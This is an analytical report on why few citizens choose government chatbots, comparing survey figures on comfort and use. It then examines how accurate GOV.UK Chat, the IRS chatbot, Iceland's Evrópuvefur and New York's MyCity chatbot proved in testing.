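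Older participants were a little more willing to use the chatbot. A 70-year-old scored about 0.4 points higher than a 40-year-old whose other answers were the same. Older people who join online panels are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age, but the result is still evidence against the idea that chatbots mainly put off older people.

The experiment leaves a big gap in explaining Gartner's 2%, because participants read about a character who had already chosen the chatbot and could not say that they would rather phone. Alishani and Homburg acknowledge this and suggest that future studies compare chatbots with other channels. Hemesath and Tepe's (2024) *Public value positions and design preferences toward AI-based chatbots in e-government* has a similar limitation. It reports a conjoint experiment, in which citizens and municipal front desk officers judged chatbot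 designs whose features the researchers varied at random. A person can have firm views about the best design for a government chatbot and still prefer to phone.

### What users of city chatbots say

Abbas and colleagues interviewed 15 residents of three Norwegian municipalities, who had been asked to use the chatbot Kommune-Kari at least twice in the week beforehand. Most had found earlier chatbots unsatisfactory, but most thought better of this one. They valued its constant availability and its help in finding their way around municipal services, but they weighed these benefits against those of the municipality's other digital channels. People may therefore see little reason to use even a chatbot that works if the website also meets their needs.

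Residents of Atlanta had a worse experience. The city's 311 service, which takes non-emergency requests such as reports of potholes and missed rubbish collections, added a chatbot in 2023. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 16 people, mostly residents, and 144 comments that users left after a chat. The chatbot matched keywords to a fixed list of problems, then made people confirm the match from a long menu, often over several rounds. "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" one user wrote. Another could only open a case about a pavement problem by reporting it as a street problem.

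Interviewees in Atlanta blamed this on the limits of the technology rather than on the government. They expected the chatbot to do at least as well as a staff member, who would have understood the pavement problem immediately. The chatbot handled about 1.8% to 2.6% of the city's 311 requests in 2023 and 2024. These figures are close to Gartner's 2%, but they are based on actual requests about local problems and come from an old-fashioned chatbot in its first two years.

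Both studies are small and included few people with no interest in the service. The Norwegian participants had all dealt with their municipality online before, and most of the Atlanta participants were interested in civic affairs. People who avoid chatbots altogether may have other reasons.

### Habit, exposure, fit or distrust?

The best-supported explanation is that people choose a channel to fit the task. In the British survey, preference for the phone was 27 points higher for urgent queries than for simple ones. Dutch interviewees described the same shift almost 20 years earlier. If people simply followed habit, their preferences should not change with the problem. Fit explains well why people with difficult or frightening problems don't start with a chatbot.

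It doesn't explain why so few people start with a chatbot for simple matters, which is what the Polish respondents thought chatbots were good for. Habit is a likely reason, and so is that email and online forms already handle these matters well enough. Habit would also explain the phone's steady popularity in America and the small changes in Accenture's surveys. But none of the surveys measured habit directly, and people might keep choosing the phone because it works best for them.

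Lack of exposure is hard to separate from habit. The 57% in Gartner's survey who have never used a government assistant have presumably been using other channels, so they are both unfamiliar with chatbots and used to the alternatives. In Norway, people still compared the chatbot with other channels after a week's practice, but 15 interviews can't show how many would have changed their first choice.

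Distrust of government is the weakest explanation. It applies to every channel an agency runs, and in Estonia it had little or no connection with intended use. Doubts about the chatbot's answers are a much more plausible explanation, but they are hard to distinguish from a poor fit between the chatbot and the task. When the woman with the stopped housing benefit avoids the chatbot because she thinks it will misunderstand her case, she is both distrusting it and matching the channel to the task.

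An experiment could separate these explanations better than more surveys would. Researchers could ask people to either change an address or dispute a payment, let half of them practise first with a working chatbot, and then let everyone choose between the chatbot, the website and a phone line with a known wait. If practice made the chatbot more popular only for the address change, lack of exposure would matter only where the task already suits a chatbot. If practice made no difference even for the address change, habit or the quality of the website would be the more likely explanation.

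## Why do other surveys find most people comfortable with government chatbots?

Five months after Gartner's report, Carrasco, Littig and colleagues at the management consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published the results of a much larger survey. *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity* (2026) reported that 66% of people were comfortable with governments offering round-the-clock information and services through chatbots and similar tools. This figure and Gartner's 2% can both be right, because a person can be comfortable with a chatbot and still prefer to phone.

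### BCG's survey of 44 countries

BCG has surveyed citizens about digital government every two years since 2012. The 2026 edition had 48,500 respondents in 44 countries (BCG, 2026), including all ten in Gartner's citizen survey.

Respondents said how comfortable they were with nine ways a government might use AI. They were most comfortable with chatbots, virtual assistants and autonomous agents that give round-the-clock access, with 66% very or somewhat comfortable, 28% uncomfortable and 6% who didn't know. They were least comfortable with automated decisions on who gets access to public services, but even there 52% were comfortable and 41% uncomfortable. The share who were comfortable was only 14 points lower for a system that can refuse someone a benefit than for a chatbot that can look up opening hours, so many respondents were probably expressing a general feeling about AI more than a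 view of each use.

In answer to another question, 65% wanted a human involved in every case or at least in complex ones, while 22% were happy for AI to handle both simple and complex services. This fits the British and Dutch evidence that people want a person when a problem gets difficult. Support for using AI in basic transactions had risen five points since 2024.

Europe was the most cautious region. More than a third of Europeans wanted humans to provide the service, with AI in a supporting role at most, whereas 78% of respondents in the Middle East and Africa were open to dealing with AI directly. BCG puts Europe's comfort with AI nine percentage points below the global average. If the same gap applied to chatbots, about 57% of Europeans would be comfortable with them. Gartner's sample was more European than BCG's, but that explains very little of the difference between BCG's 66% and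 Gartner's 2%.

Views varied much more with how people rated their AI skills. Only 9% of those with no AI experience thought the benefits of AI in government outweighed the risks, compared with 59% of self-described experts. Among respondents who rated themselves intermediate or better, 60% would let an AI agent act for them, compared with 36% of the rest, although experts were more guarded than the group just below them. Carrasco and colleagues conclude that exposure makes people more receptive. That may well be true, but people who already like AI also use it more and are more likely to become good at it.

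BCG asked respondents to pick their top two concerns about governments' use of AI. Job losses were the most common, at 32%, followed by the accuracy of results at 30%. Ethical issues and people's ability to cope with AI each got 24%, and only 7% had no concerns. Someone worried about job losses may still be happy to ask a chatbot when the council collects garden waste. Doubts about accuracy are a better reason to avoid it, and they had grown by about two percentage points since 2024.

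### Who answers surveys like this?

BCG sells advice to governments on digital services and AI, and its report ends with six recommended steps for them. BCG therefore has a reason to stress openness to AI, though the report also includes figures less favorable to AI.

The sample is a bigger problem. BCG surveyed self-described regular internet users online, then called the results representative of the general population with a margin of error of 5 points. The results can't represent people who are rarely or never online, and countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh have many of them. BCG says it sampled at random but doesn't say from what list. If it used volunteer panels, the margin of error means little, for the same reasons as in Gartner's survey.

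Volunteers also differ from other internet users. *Who are the online panelists and why they cannot represent the general population* (Legleye, Chauvet and colleagues, 2025) used an official French survey that selected people at random and asked whether they had ever belonged to an online panel. The 712 who had were more active online than other internet users. For example, they posted more messages and more often pursued claims to rights or social benefits. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income and other characteristics, so weighting a panel to match the population's age and sex would not remove them.

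American data give a rough idea of how much this could matter. In the *2025 Consumer Digital Government Adoption Index* (2025) from PayIt, which sells online payment services to state and local agencies, 28% of an online sample said they never used AI for personal things. Yan's *What the Data Really Say About Americans’ AI Use* (2025) put the figure at 51% the same summer. Her data came from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC designed to reach people whom online surveys often miss.

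Non-users are also less comfortable with AI in government. PayIt found that 32% of people who never used AI were comfortable with it, compared with 72% of daily users and 50% of all respondents. If non-users made up 51% of the sample instead of 28%, and comfort within each group stayed the same, the overall figure would fall from 50% to about 44%. A sample with too many people willing to use AI can therefore make a minority look like a majority, but that can't explain the gap between 2% and 66%.

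### Comfort is a low bar

People can be comfortable with the government offering a service they don't plan to use. BCG asked whether people minded the government offering a chatbot, but not whether they would use it or what they would give up for it. The question also mentioned round-the-clock access, so some of the 66% may have liked that access more than the chatbot itself.

BCG's figures suggest that much of this comfort is lukewarm. About 36% of respondents thought the benefits of AI in government outweighed the risks, based on an average of BCG's five skill groups weighted by size. Since 66% were comfortable with government chatbots, at least 30% were comfortable without holding that view. BCG also reports that 70% had a neutral or positive view of AI, up five points since 2024. But the share who saw more benefits than risks rose by only 0.4 points, so most of the increase seems to be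 in neutral views.

BCG's comfort scale had no neutral point, which pushes undecided people towards "somewhat comfortable" or "somewhat uncomfortable". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 10 with 5 counted as neutral. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 43% were confident that services would suit individual needs better, but only 32% were confident that agencies would protect personal information, and 35% were not confident of any of the six outcomes.

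About a quarter of the OECD's respondents were neutral or didn't know. If they had split evenly between the two sides, the share confident in better services would have been about 55%, much closer to BCG's result. The OECD's question was also harder to agree with, since someone can be comfortable with an agency trying a chatbot but doubt that it will improve the service.

People also become less comfortable with AI as it does more. PayIt (2026) surveyed 1,038 American adults in July 2026 and asked 815 of them about AI in state and local government.

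| What the AI would do | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Answer questions about services and policies | 65% |
| Help complete a task, such as paying a bill | 59% |
| Help resolve a problem or complaint | 54% |
| Assess eligibility for a benefit | 49% |

When asked about AI in government services in general, 53% of respondents were comfortable with it, compared with 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2024. Only 32% would let an AI agent complete applications, payments and other government business for them, while 37% would not and 31% were unsure.

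PayIt has a commercial interest in getting more people to deal with agencies online, and it asked these questions only of people who had completed a government transaction online in the previous 18 months. The other 223 respondents, about half of whom said they preferred offline channels, might well have been less comfortable with chatbots.

### From comfort to use

Gartner's survey of company customers is the best evidence on the gap between what people say and what they do. In it, 49% would have been willing to use a chatbot, but only 7% had used one in their latest contact. Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, including people who buy for a business.

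With this survey, there are figures for four different things that surveys ask about chatbots:

| What the survey measures | Result | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with government offering chatbots | 66% | Internet users in 44 countries (BCG) |
| Willingness to use a company's chatbot | 49% | Customers of companies (Gartner) |
| Chatbot as first choice for government services | 2% | Citizens of ten countries (Gartner) |
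| Chatbot used in latest contact with a company | 7% | Customers of companies (Gartner) |

The first three should normally fall in this order, because almost everyone who would start with a chatbot is also willing to use one, and most people who are willing to use one don't mind it being there. The reverse is not true, since someone may be comfortable with their council running a chatbot for other people but not want to type their own questions into it.

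One would expect the figure for customers' latest use to be the lowest, because obstacles can stop people who intend to use a chatbot. The organisation may not have one, the customer may not notice it, or the problem may be too complicated. Availability alone could make a big difference. If only half of the customers had a chatbot available, the 7% who used one would be 14% of those who could.

But people also use channels that they wouldn't have chosen. YouGov's *A deep dive into British customer service preferences* (2025) reports that 18% of Britons tend to use chatbots to contact businesses, while only 1% prefer them. Email has a similar gap, with 74% using it and 33% preferring it. YouGov's *How Americans prefer to contact businesses for customer service* gives the same two figures for chatbots in the United States, and suggests that people take the channels available to them. A customer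 who wants to phone may find only a chat window on the website. Latest use should therefore usually be lower than willingness, but it can easily be higher than first choice, as it is in the table.

YouGov's 1% is also the closest match to Gartner's 2%, because both figures measure how many people choose a chatbot first. YouGov's figure is for businesses rather than government, but it makes Gartner's look much less unusual.

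The four results come from different people and mostly concern different services, so the differences between them don't measure how many people counted in one result would not be counted in the next. Measuring that would require asking the same citizens all four questions about the same agency.

Growing familiarity with AI does not seem to have closed the gap. BCG found that the share of people using AI at least weekly rose by 26 points in two years, to 64%. But Gartner (2026) found no statistically significant change in the use of company chatbots since 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. This casts doubt on Lacheca's expectation that citizens will turn to government assistants as such tools become common elsewhere, because the tools are already common and customers still rarely use the ones companies provide.

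### Customers can leave, but citizens usually can't

Only 27% of the customers in Gartner's survey would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. The similar figure of 25% in the citizen survey counts the opposite group, past users of government assistants who have little or no wish to go back, whatever their experience was like.

Eric Keller, the Gartner analyst who presented the customer survey, argues that people avoid chatbots that have misunderstood them, given them generic information or made it harder to reach a person. There is no obvious reason this would be different for a tax office. He advises companies to start with a few types of problem that the chatbot reliably solves, and to expand only once it works well. Government agencies have even more reason to do this, because many people deal with a given agency only every few years. Someone a passport chatbot failed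 to help in 2019 may still avoid it when she next renews, even if the agency has since replaced the software.

People probably also want access to a human when they use government services. Gartner found that 87% of customers consider access to a human agent essential when companies use generative AI in customer service. That share may be even higher for government, because CCMA's British survey, which covered both sectors, concluded that people are more comfortable with self-service in many commercial sectors than in public services, according to Think Digital Partners.

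However, a bad chatbot has different consequences for a company than for a government office. A customer who gives up on a phone company's chatbot can move to a competitor, and the company loses money. Someone waiting for a tax refund has only one tax office. If its chatbot fails him, he'll phone, visit or give up on the refund. The tax office doesn't lose him as a customer in any of these cases, and it saves money if he gives up. It therefore gets a weaker warning that its chatbot is bad than a company would, and may leave it running for longer.

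This also makes chatbot use a poorer guide to preference in government than in business. If a council closes its front desk and cuts its phone hours, more residents will use the chatbot, even if they like it no better than before. A company that did the same would risk losing customers to a competitor that still answers the phone.

### Do governments lose more by moving slowly?

BCG states in the press release for its survey that governments have "more to lose by moving too slowly" with AI than by moving too quickly, and supports this with a comparison of countries. People are more satisfied with their government's digital services in countries where they tend to think it is adopting AI at about the right pace than in countries where they tend to find it too slow. Carrasco and colleagues found no comparable drop in satisfaction where people think the government is moving too fast.

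This is a correlation across 44 countries, and it could have several other causes. People who struggle with a slow, confusing tax website may conclude from it that their government is behind on technology in general, including AI. A well-run government may also build good websites and introduce AI sensibly, so its citizens approve of both without one opinion causing the other. And people in some countries answer all kinds of survey questions more positively, which would raise both reported satisfaction and the share who call the pace "about right".

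The lack of a link for "too fast" is also weak evidence. If few people in any country hold that view, or if about the same share hold it everywhere, a comparison of 44 countries could easily miss a real effect. BCG doesn't publish the shares or the strength of either association.

A pattern across countries may also not hold among the people in them. The OECD found that people who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI, but that countries with high trust are not necessarily more optimistic. BCG's finding could be the reverse, with a clear link between countries but none between individuals. BCG could use its existing data to test whether people who find their government too slow are less satisfied than others in the same country. It could also compare its surveys from different years to see whether satisfaction rises after a government speeds up.

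Even a solid link with satisfaction would not reflect the worst that can happen when a government moves too fast. Carrasco and colleagues describe a European government that used a self-learning algorithm to look for fraud in child benefits. The algorithm flagged parents who had made minor mistakes on forms as probable fraudsters. The scandal brought down the government and cost an estimated $13 billion or more. This is evidently the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which officials wrongly accused 26,000 families, according to the OECD. The system was not a chatbot, and a wrong answer about opening hours will never do that much damage. But disasters like this, though extremely expensive, are so rare that they barely show up in a comparison of average satisfaction across countries in a single year.

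BCG's more modest advice is easier to defend. The firm tells governments not to build AI on top of a broken service and to let people appeal to a human. About a third of its respondents chose such appeals as one of the two things that would most increase their trust in governments' use of AI.

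## How well do government chatbots answer questions?

Accuracy was one of the most common concerns about government AI in BCG's survey. Whether people are right to worry depends on the chatbot. Auditors found many faults in a rule-based chatbot at the US tax agency. The UK government has published detailed test results for GOV.UK Chat, which is built on a language model, and outsiders have since tested it too.

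### A rule-based chatbot at the US tax agency

Since December 2021, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run a chatbot mainly for people with unpaid tax or missing returns. Users choose from menus or type into a search box, and the chatbot returns prepared text. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, tested it in March 2025. According to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), the chatbot failed to recognise 44 of 53 search terms or responded to them inadequately. Typing "Debit Card" brought back only the opening menu, and some terms produced programming code. The menus worked better, though TIGTA found something to improve in 29 of the 206 menu paths it followed, such as a broken link or a tax form without instructions.

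The IRS told the auditors that it had since fixed the links and the inadequate responses, but it had never assessed whether its chat applications were accurate or effective. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked users whether the information had helped and thanked them for their feedback, but nobody at the IRS collected or read it. Many of the people in Gartner's survey who had tried a government assistant may have used one like this.

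### One question's route through GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions using the site's guidance. The software finds relevant official pages and gives them to one of Anthropic's Claude language models to answer from, a method called retrieval. GDS opened the chatbot to users of the GOV.UK app in March 2026 and launched it officially in May.

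In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people on low incomes, asked GOV.UK Chat a series of tax questions. In one, described in LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), a pensioner with a £33,000 pension asks whether to give back the "heating payment", meaning the winter fuel payment, which pensioners may have to repay if their total taxable income is over £35,000. Only the answer to LITRG's question is public, but two Government Digital Service documents describe the system and show how it would handle such a question. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) is one, and *DSIT*, the official transparency record for the version tested in late 2025, is the other.

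The software first searches the question for personal data, and rejects it if it finds a pattern typical of a phone number, email address or bank card. A question that mentions a pension of £33,000 passes. One that includes a name or describes an illness would also pass, because neither follows a fixed pattern. The check can also reject harmless questions, since any 16-digit reference number looks like a card number.

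A language model then classifies the question, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something GOV.UK can answer, and selects a way to respond. If the question is ambiguous, it can ask the user to clarify. A separate filter blocks inappropriate questions. The system can also turn away reasonable questions. Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the consumer group Which?, asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate and was told "I cannot give advice". The system may also answer when it should first ask for more information. The heating question needed a follow-up about other income, and LITRG doesn't mention getting one.

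The next step is retrieval. The software has split about 100,000 GOV.UK pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 searchable passages. A second AI model converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers, so that text with similar meanings has similar lists. The software then picks the passages closest to the question, giving preference to current and authoritative pages. A search for "heating payment" can therefore find a page that only uses the words "winter fuel payment". But if a rule is in one passage and its exception in another, the software may find only the rule. Some material isn't in the collection. *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), from the accountancy body ICAEW, warns that the chatbot draws on the tax authority's guidance but not its more technical manuals, so it may not suit complex questions.

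The language model now drafts an answer, with instructions to use only these passages. It may still draw on what it learned about British tax in training. It can also misapply the right passage. The answer to the heating question began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment," and only later suggested checking whether the pensioner's income was over the threshold. The "no" is correct only if the pensioner's other taxable income is £2,000 or less. A part-time job paying £3,000 a year would bring the total to £36,000, which is over the threshold.

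A language model checks the draft answer for advice, tone and quality before the user sees it. This check can block a useful answer. On the third attempt, Flanagan got a message that the response had not met the chatbot's content guidelines. The check can also let a misleading answer through, probably because a missing condition is harder to detect than a rude or absurd sentence.

GOV.UK Chat shows its answers with links to the pages behind them and a reminder to check those pages. The terms of use, in the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), make users responsible for checking the accuracy of answers. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that in an early pilot with about 1,000 invited users, some dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. LITRG fears that people will read only the first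 line. Those who do check are saved the time of finding the right page, but they still have to read it.

### How the team scored the answers

The developers judged each new version by six criteria. The right-hand column gives an invented example of a failure for each.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer follows the retrieved GOV.UK pages | A figure comes from the model's training data |
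| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles questions outside its scope correctly | The chatbot refuses a question that GOV.UK covers |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK | The income threshold is wrong |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | The threshold is missing |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | Two people ask the same thing and get different answers |
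| Reputational safety | The answer is not inappropriate or harmful | The chatbot insults a user |

Automated tests cover a large number of answers. The team wrote ideal answers to a set of test questions, and a language model compares the chatbot's answers with them. It measures precision, the share of the chatbot's facts that are right, and recall, the share of the necessary facts that the chatbot includes. If the ideal answer contains four facts and the chatbot gives two of them correctly and nothing else, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. The first line of the heating answer would have low recall.

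People also score GOV.UK Chat's answers. In a web pilot with about 10,000 users, staff reviewed and scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. In a later four-week app pilot, they reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard that GOV.UK applies to its published content, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Answers that fail are often correct on part of the question.

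By this measure, accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. The team credits its data scientists' work and better language models. The Government Digital Service (2026) reports that performance stayed at the same level in the weeks after the March release. If the 90% comes from the app pilot, it is based on more than 1,000 answers, so random sampling error would be less than two percentage points either way.

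A bigger uncertainty is who marked the answers. The team that built the chatbot also ran the tests, and it doesn't say how many of the scores came from experts and how many from software. In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government spokesperson in the House of Lords, said that the assessment also included independent evaluation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but the 90% is the team's own figure. Publishing a few hundred questions with their answers and scores would let tax or benefits advisers check the marking.

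The chatbot answers 88% of questions within its scope, meaning those that government guidance covers. It must answer a smaller share of all questions. Users of the app pilot asked 2,670 questions, and the team reviewed 1,338 that were within scope. If all the others were out of scope, about 44% of the total got an answer. The true share is probably higher, because the team may have reviewed only some of the questions within scope.

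The chatbot takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer. The newest language models were more accurate but slower, and the team chose accuracy. Each draft is also checked before the user sees it, so the team would have to redesign its safeguards to show an answer as the model writes it. The wait is much shorter than a phone queue, but people can also search GOV.UK. Early tests found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing the site, but only "comparable" to searching it. Someone used to searching therefore has little reason to start with the chatbot, unless the answer is spread over several pages.

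### Nine answers in a hundred

If 100 people each ask a question within the chatbot's scope, about 88 get an answer. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to those answers, about 79 people get an accurate answer, 9 get one that is wrong or incomplete, and 12 get none. The 12 know they have to look elsewhere, but the 9 can't tell that anything is wrong with their answers unless they check.

A wrong answer about opening hours does little harm, because someone who finds the office closed loses an hour and knows immediately that the answer was wrong. A mistake about tax or benefits can cost far more and take years to come to light. LITRG asked the chatbot whether someone who gives a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax, the tax on the increase in an asset's value. The chatbot said no, but the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value. If the owner bought the house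 as an investment for £150,000 and it is now worth £250,000, they could owe tax on a gain of about £100,000 without having received any money, and they would find this out only after giving the house away.

The chatbot probably also makes more errors on some kinds of question than on others. If half of all questions are easy and it gets 98% of those right, it needs to get only 82% of the harder half right to reach 90% overall. The team has not published the chatbot's accuracy by topic or by the harm an error could cause, which would be more useful to a benefits claimant than the overall figure.

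### Dan Neidle's criticism

When GOV.UK Chat officially launched in May 2026, former tax lawyer Dan Neidle told The Times that it gave "misleading" answers to tax questions. He also thought it seemed to offer advice, particularly on childcare, although the government says it doesn't (National Technology News, *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). His examples included the income thresholds for tax-free childcare and the rules on capital gains tax (Horton, 2026, *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*).

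The Times described one exchange about childcare in detail, and it was probably one of his. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, an opinion piece by a consultancy, summarises it. The chatbot was asked what would happen to someone's tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. It reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level.

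Parents lose the scheme if their expected adjusted net income (roughly taxable income minus pension contributions) is over £100,000. This parent's salary of exactly £100,000 doesn't exceed the limit, so the chatbot's conclusion could be correct if the parent has no other income. But £50 of savings interest would put the parent over it. Someone who knew about the limit could pay a little more into a pension and stay eligible, but the reported answer gave no hint that this might be necessary.

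The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes GDS, disputed Neidle's account and told National Technology News that the chatbot had responded appropriately to his questions. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, defended the chatbot in The Times, saying that it had gone through extremely tough testing and gave far more accurate answers than staff do. No correction seems to have followed.

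If The Times reported the childcare exchange accurately, the department's reply is hard to accept in that case. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, and an answer that omits the income limit doesn't. Neidle's examples are still compatible with 90% accuracy, because an expert will find plenty of errors in a chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong. LITRG's test suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%, though it used far fewer questions. LITRG did find some answers good. When asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant having to file a tax return, the chatbot gave the correct £10,000 threshold for savings income and said that other factors could still require a return.

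Murray may be right that the chatbot makes fewer mistakes than staff do, but to show it he would need to test both on the same questions. Helpline staff also have advantages that a test of single answers would not measure. They can ask the parent about other income, and some can look at the caller's records. GDS found that some users wanted an adviser with access to their personal information, and it is working on a way to transfer users to departments' support staff.

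Making the chatbot more cautious would prevent some misleading answers, but more people would have Flanagan's experience with inheritance tax. For the heating and childcare questions, it would be better for the chatbot to ask about the missing income. GDS has already added clarifying questions for ambiguous wording, but these two questions are worded clearly enough. The chatbot would have to detect from the rules that a fact about the person is missing.

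### Chosen pages or the open web?

GOV.UK Chat uses only official guidance, which keeps out unreliable sources but leaves it without an answer when the guidance doesn't cover a question. A chatbot that searches the whole web has fewer gaps. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches before the relaunch of Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but editorially independent service that answers Icelanders' questions about the European Union. Iceland was preparing for a referendum in August 2026 on whether to resume talks on joining the EU.

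The researchers generated 287 questions with AI and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice. For one answer, the model could use only a collection of about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013. For the other, it searched the web, with instructions to prefer reputable sources. Five reviewers then assessed 449 of the answers. They were social science students paid per answer, though the study calls them domain experts.

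With web search, 91.5% of the reviews found that the answer addressed the question, compared with 48.5% for the chosen articles. When the articles didn't cover a question, the model usually said that it lacked the information. Among the answers that did address the question, 89% of those from the articles were factually accurate and 85% of those from the web, a difference small enough to be chance. Multiplying these shares gives a rough comparison with GOV.UK Chat:

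| Out of 100 questions | Accurate answer | Inaccurate answer | No real answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | 79 | 9 | 12 |
| Evrópuvefur, chosen articles | 43 | 5 | 52 |
| Evrópuvefur, web search | 78 | 14 | 9 |

Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding. The British and Icelandic results are only loosely comparable because the questions were different and GDS also counts incomplete answers as inaccurate. In the Icelandic study, web search produced many more accurate answers, but also nearly three times as many inaccurate ones.

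It also led to weaker sources. Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers, compared with 6% for the chosen articles. The figures aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could object to a web page for being untrustworthy or irrelevant, but to an article only for being out of date. The web figure is still high, and most objections were about trust, often because a page was partisan or an opinion piece. Answers with a doubtful source were about as likely as the others to address the question and read well, so readers would struggle to spot them.

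Listing trusted sites in the model's instructions made little difference to which sites it cited. In a separate experiment, Einarsson and colleagues ran the web search with and without such a list. Listed sites received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it. An agency that wants a chatbot to keep to official sources therefore has to restrict what the software can retrieve, as GDS does.

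The results for the chosen articles probably make that restriction look worse than it has to be, because the articles were more than a decade old and many of the questions were about the current debate. GOV.UK Chat searches about 150 times as many pages, which departments keep updating, and it answers 88% of the questions within its scope. The study is also limited by its reviews. Reviewers could see which method had produced each answer. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and those reviewers often disagreed about whether an answer was fit to publish.

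### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City released a chatbot in the autumn of 2023 to help business owners with city rules, as part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's online services together. In 2024 reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY found that some of its answers would lead businesses to break the law. It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. It also said shops could refuse cash, which a city law had prohibited since 2020, and failed to give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

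A few days after the first story, Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *New York City's AI chatbot*, that the city had left the chatbot online. Officials added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice, improved some of the answers and apparently limited the questions it would take. With that warning, the chatbot is of little use to a business owner who wants to find out what the law requires.

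In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to questions about government services in general. Nine months later it was still a test version and did not consistently give accurate information, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). By then the city had spent more than $100 million on MyCity as a whole. The chatbot was only a small part of that, and its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

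GDS and New York City both started their chatbots in 2023, when language models were much less reliable. GDS found that its first version was not accurate enough for GOV.UK and kept testing new ones with limited groups for more than two years. New York released its version to the public and promised to fix it. When Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, almost two years after reporters first published its mistakes.

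## How many people use a government chatbot when it is offered, and do they return?

GOV.UK Chat was tested far more than New York's chatbot, but few people have used it so far. GDS added it to the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without announcing it, and over the next seven weeks more than 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users shortly after the official launch in May (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), so about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot.

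That share is close to Gartner's 2% only by coincidence. The 1.4% is higher than a first-choice figure would be because it includes anyone who typed even one question, whether out of curiosity or after searching the website without success. But it was also held down because app users had to notice Chat on their own and opt in, and many probably had nothing to ask the government that spring. If only one in five had a question, the 7,800 would be about 7% of those who did.

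GDS doesn't seem to have published a newer count. On 1 July it reported more than 600,000 downloads of the app but only "thousands" of people using Chat (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK app*, 2026). It would probably have written "tens of thousands" if it could, so the launch publicity may not have changed usage much. The government hopes that Chat will relieve its call centres. According to Trendall, some of them take around 100,000 calls a day, and officials think the chatbot could handle up to half of these. Chat received about 300 questions a day in its first seven weeks.

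Use could rise a lot once Chat is on the GOV.UK website, which has a far larger audience than the app. The Government Digital Service (GDS) announced this plan in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), and in March 2026 it expected to start testing ways of doing it later that year. People viewed guidance from the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), 672 million times in 2025–26, according to HMRC's annual report. If one in a thousand of those views led to a question, Chat would get about six times as many questions as it did in its first weeks, even if nobody's preferences changed.

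### Do people come back?

The 7,800 people asked about two questions each, but that average doesn't show how many of them returned. Everyone may have asked one question and a follow-up in a single sitting. Or 6,000 people may have asked one question and left, while the other 1,800 kept coming back and asked five each. Both cases give about the same total, but in the second, almost a quarter of users rely on the chatbot.

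In the earlier app pilot, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks, or about four each. They had agreed to test the app, so they had more reason than ordinary users to keep asking.

No large government service seems to publish the share of users who return. GDS could probably calculate it, because people sign in to the app, but a simple count of visits would be misleading. Someone who gets a clear answer about renewing a driving licence may not have another question for years, and may return the same evening if the answer was confusing. A more useful measure would be whether people who have used Chat once take their next question to Chat, the website or the phone. The closest figure so far is Gartner's finding that a quarter of past users had little or no wish to use a government assistant again, but this measures only stated willingness.

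### Satisfaction with GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service reported in March 2026 that 73% of users surveyed after the app pilot found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied with it. It didn't give the number of respondents alongside these results, but its list of methods for the app study includes an analysis of 45 survey responses about motivation, usefulness and satisfaction. The percentages are very probably based on those 45 responses.

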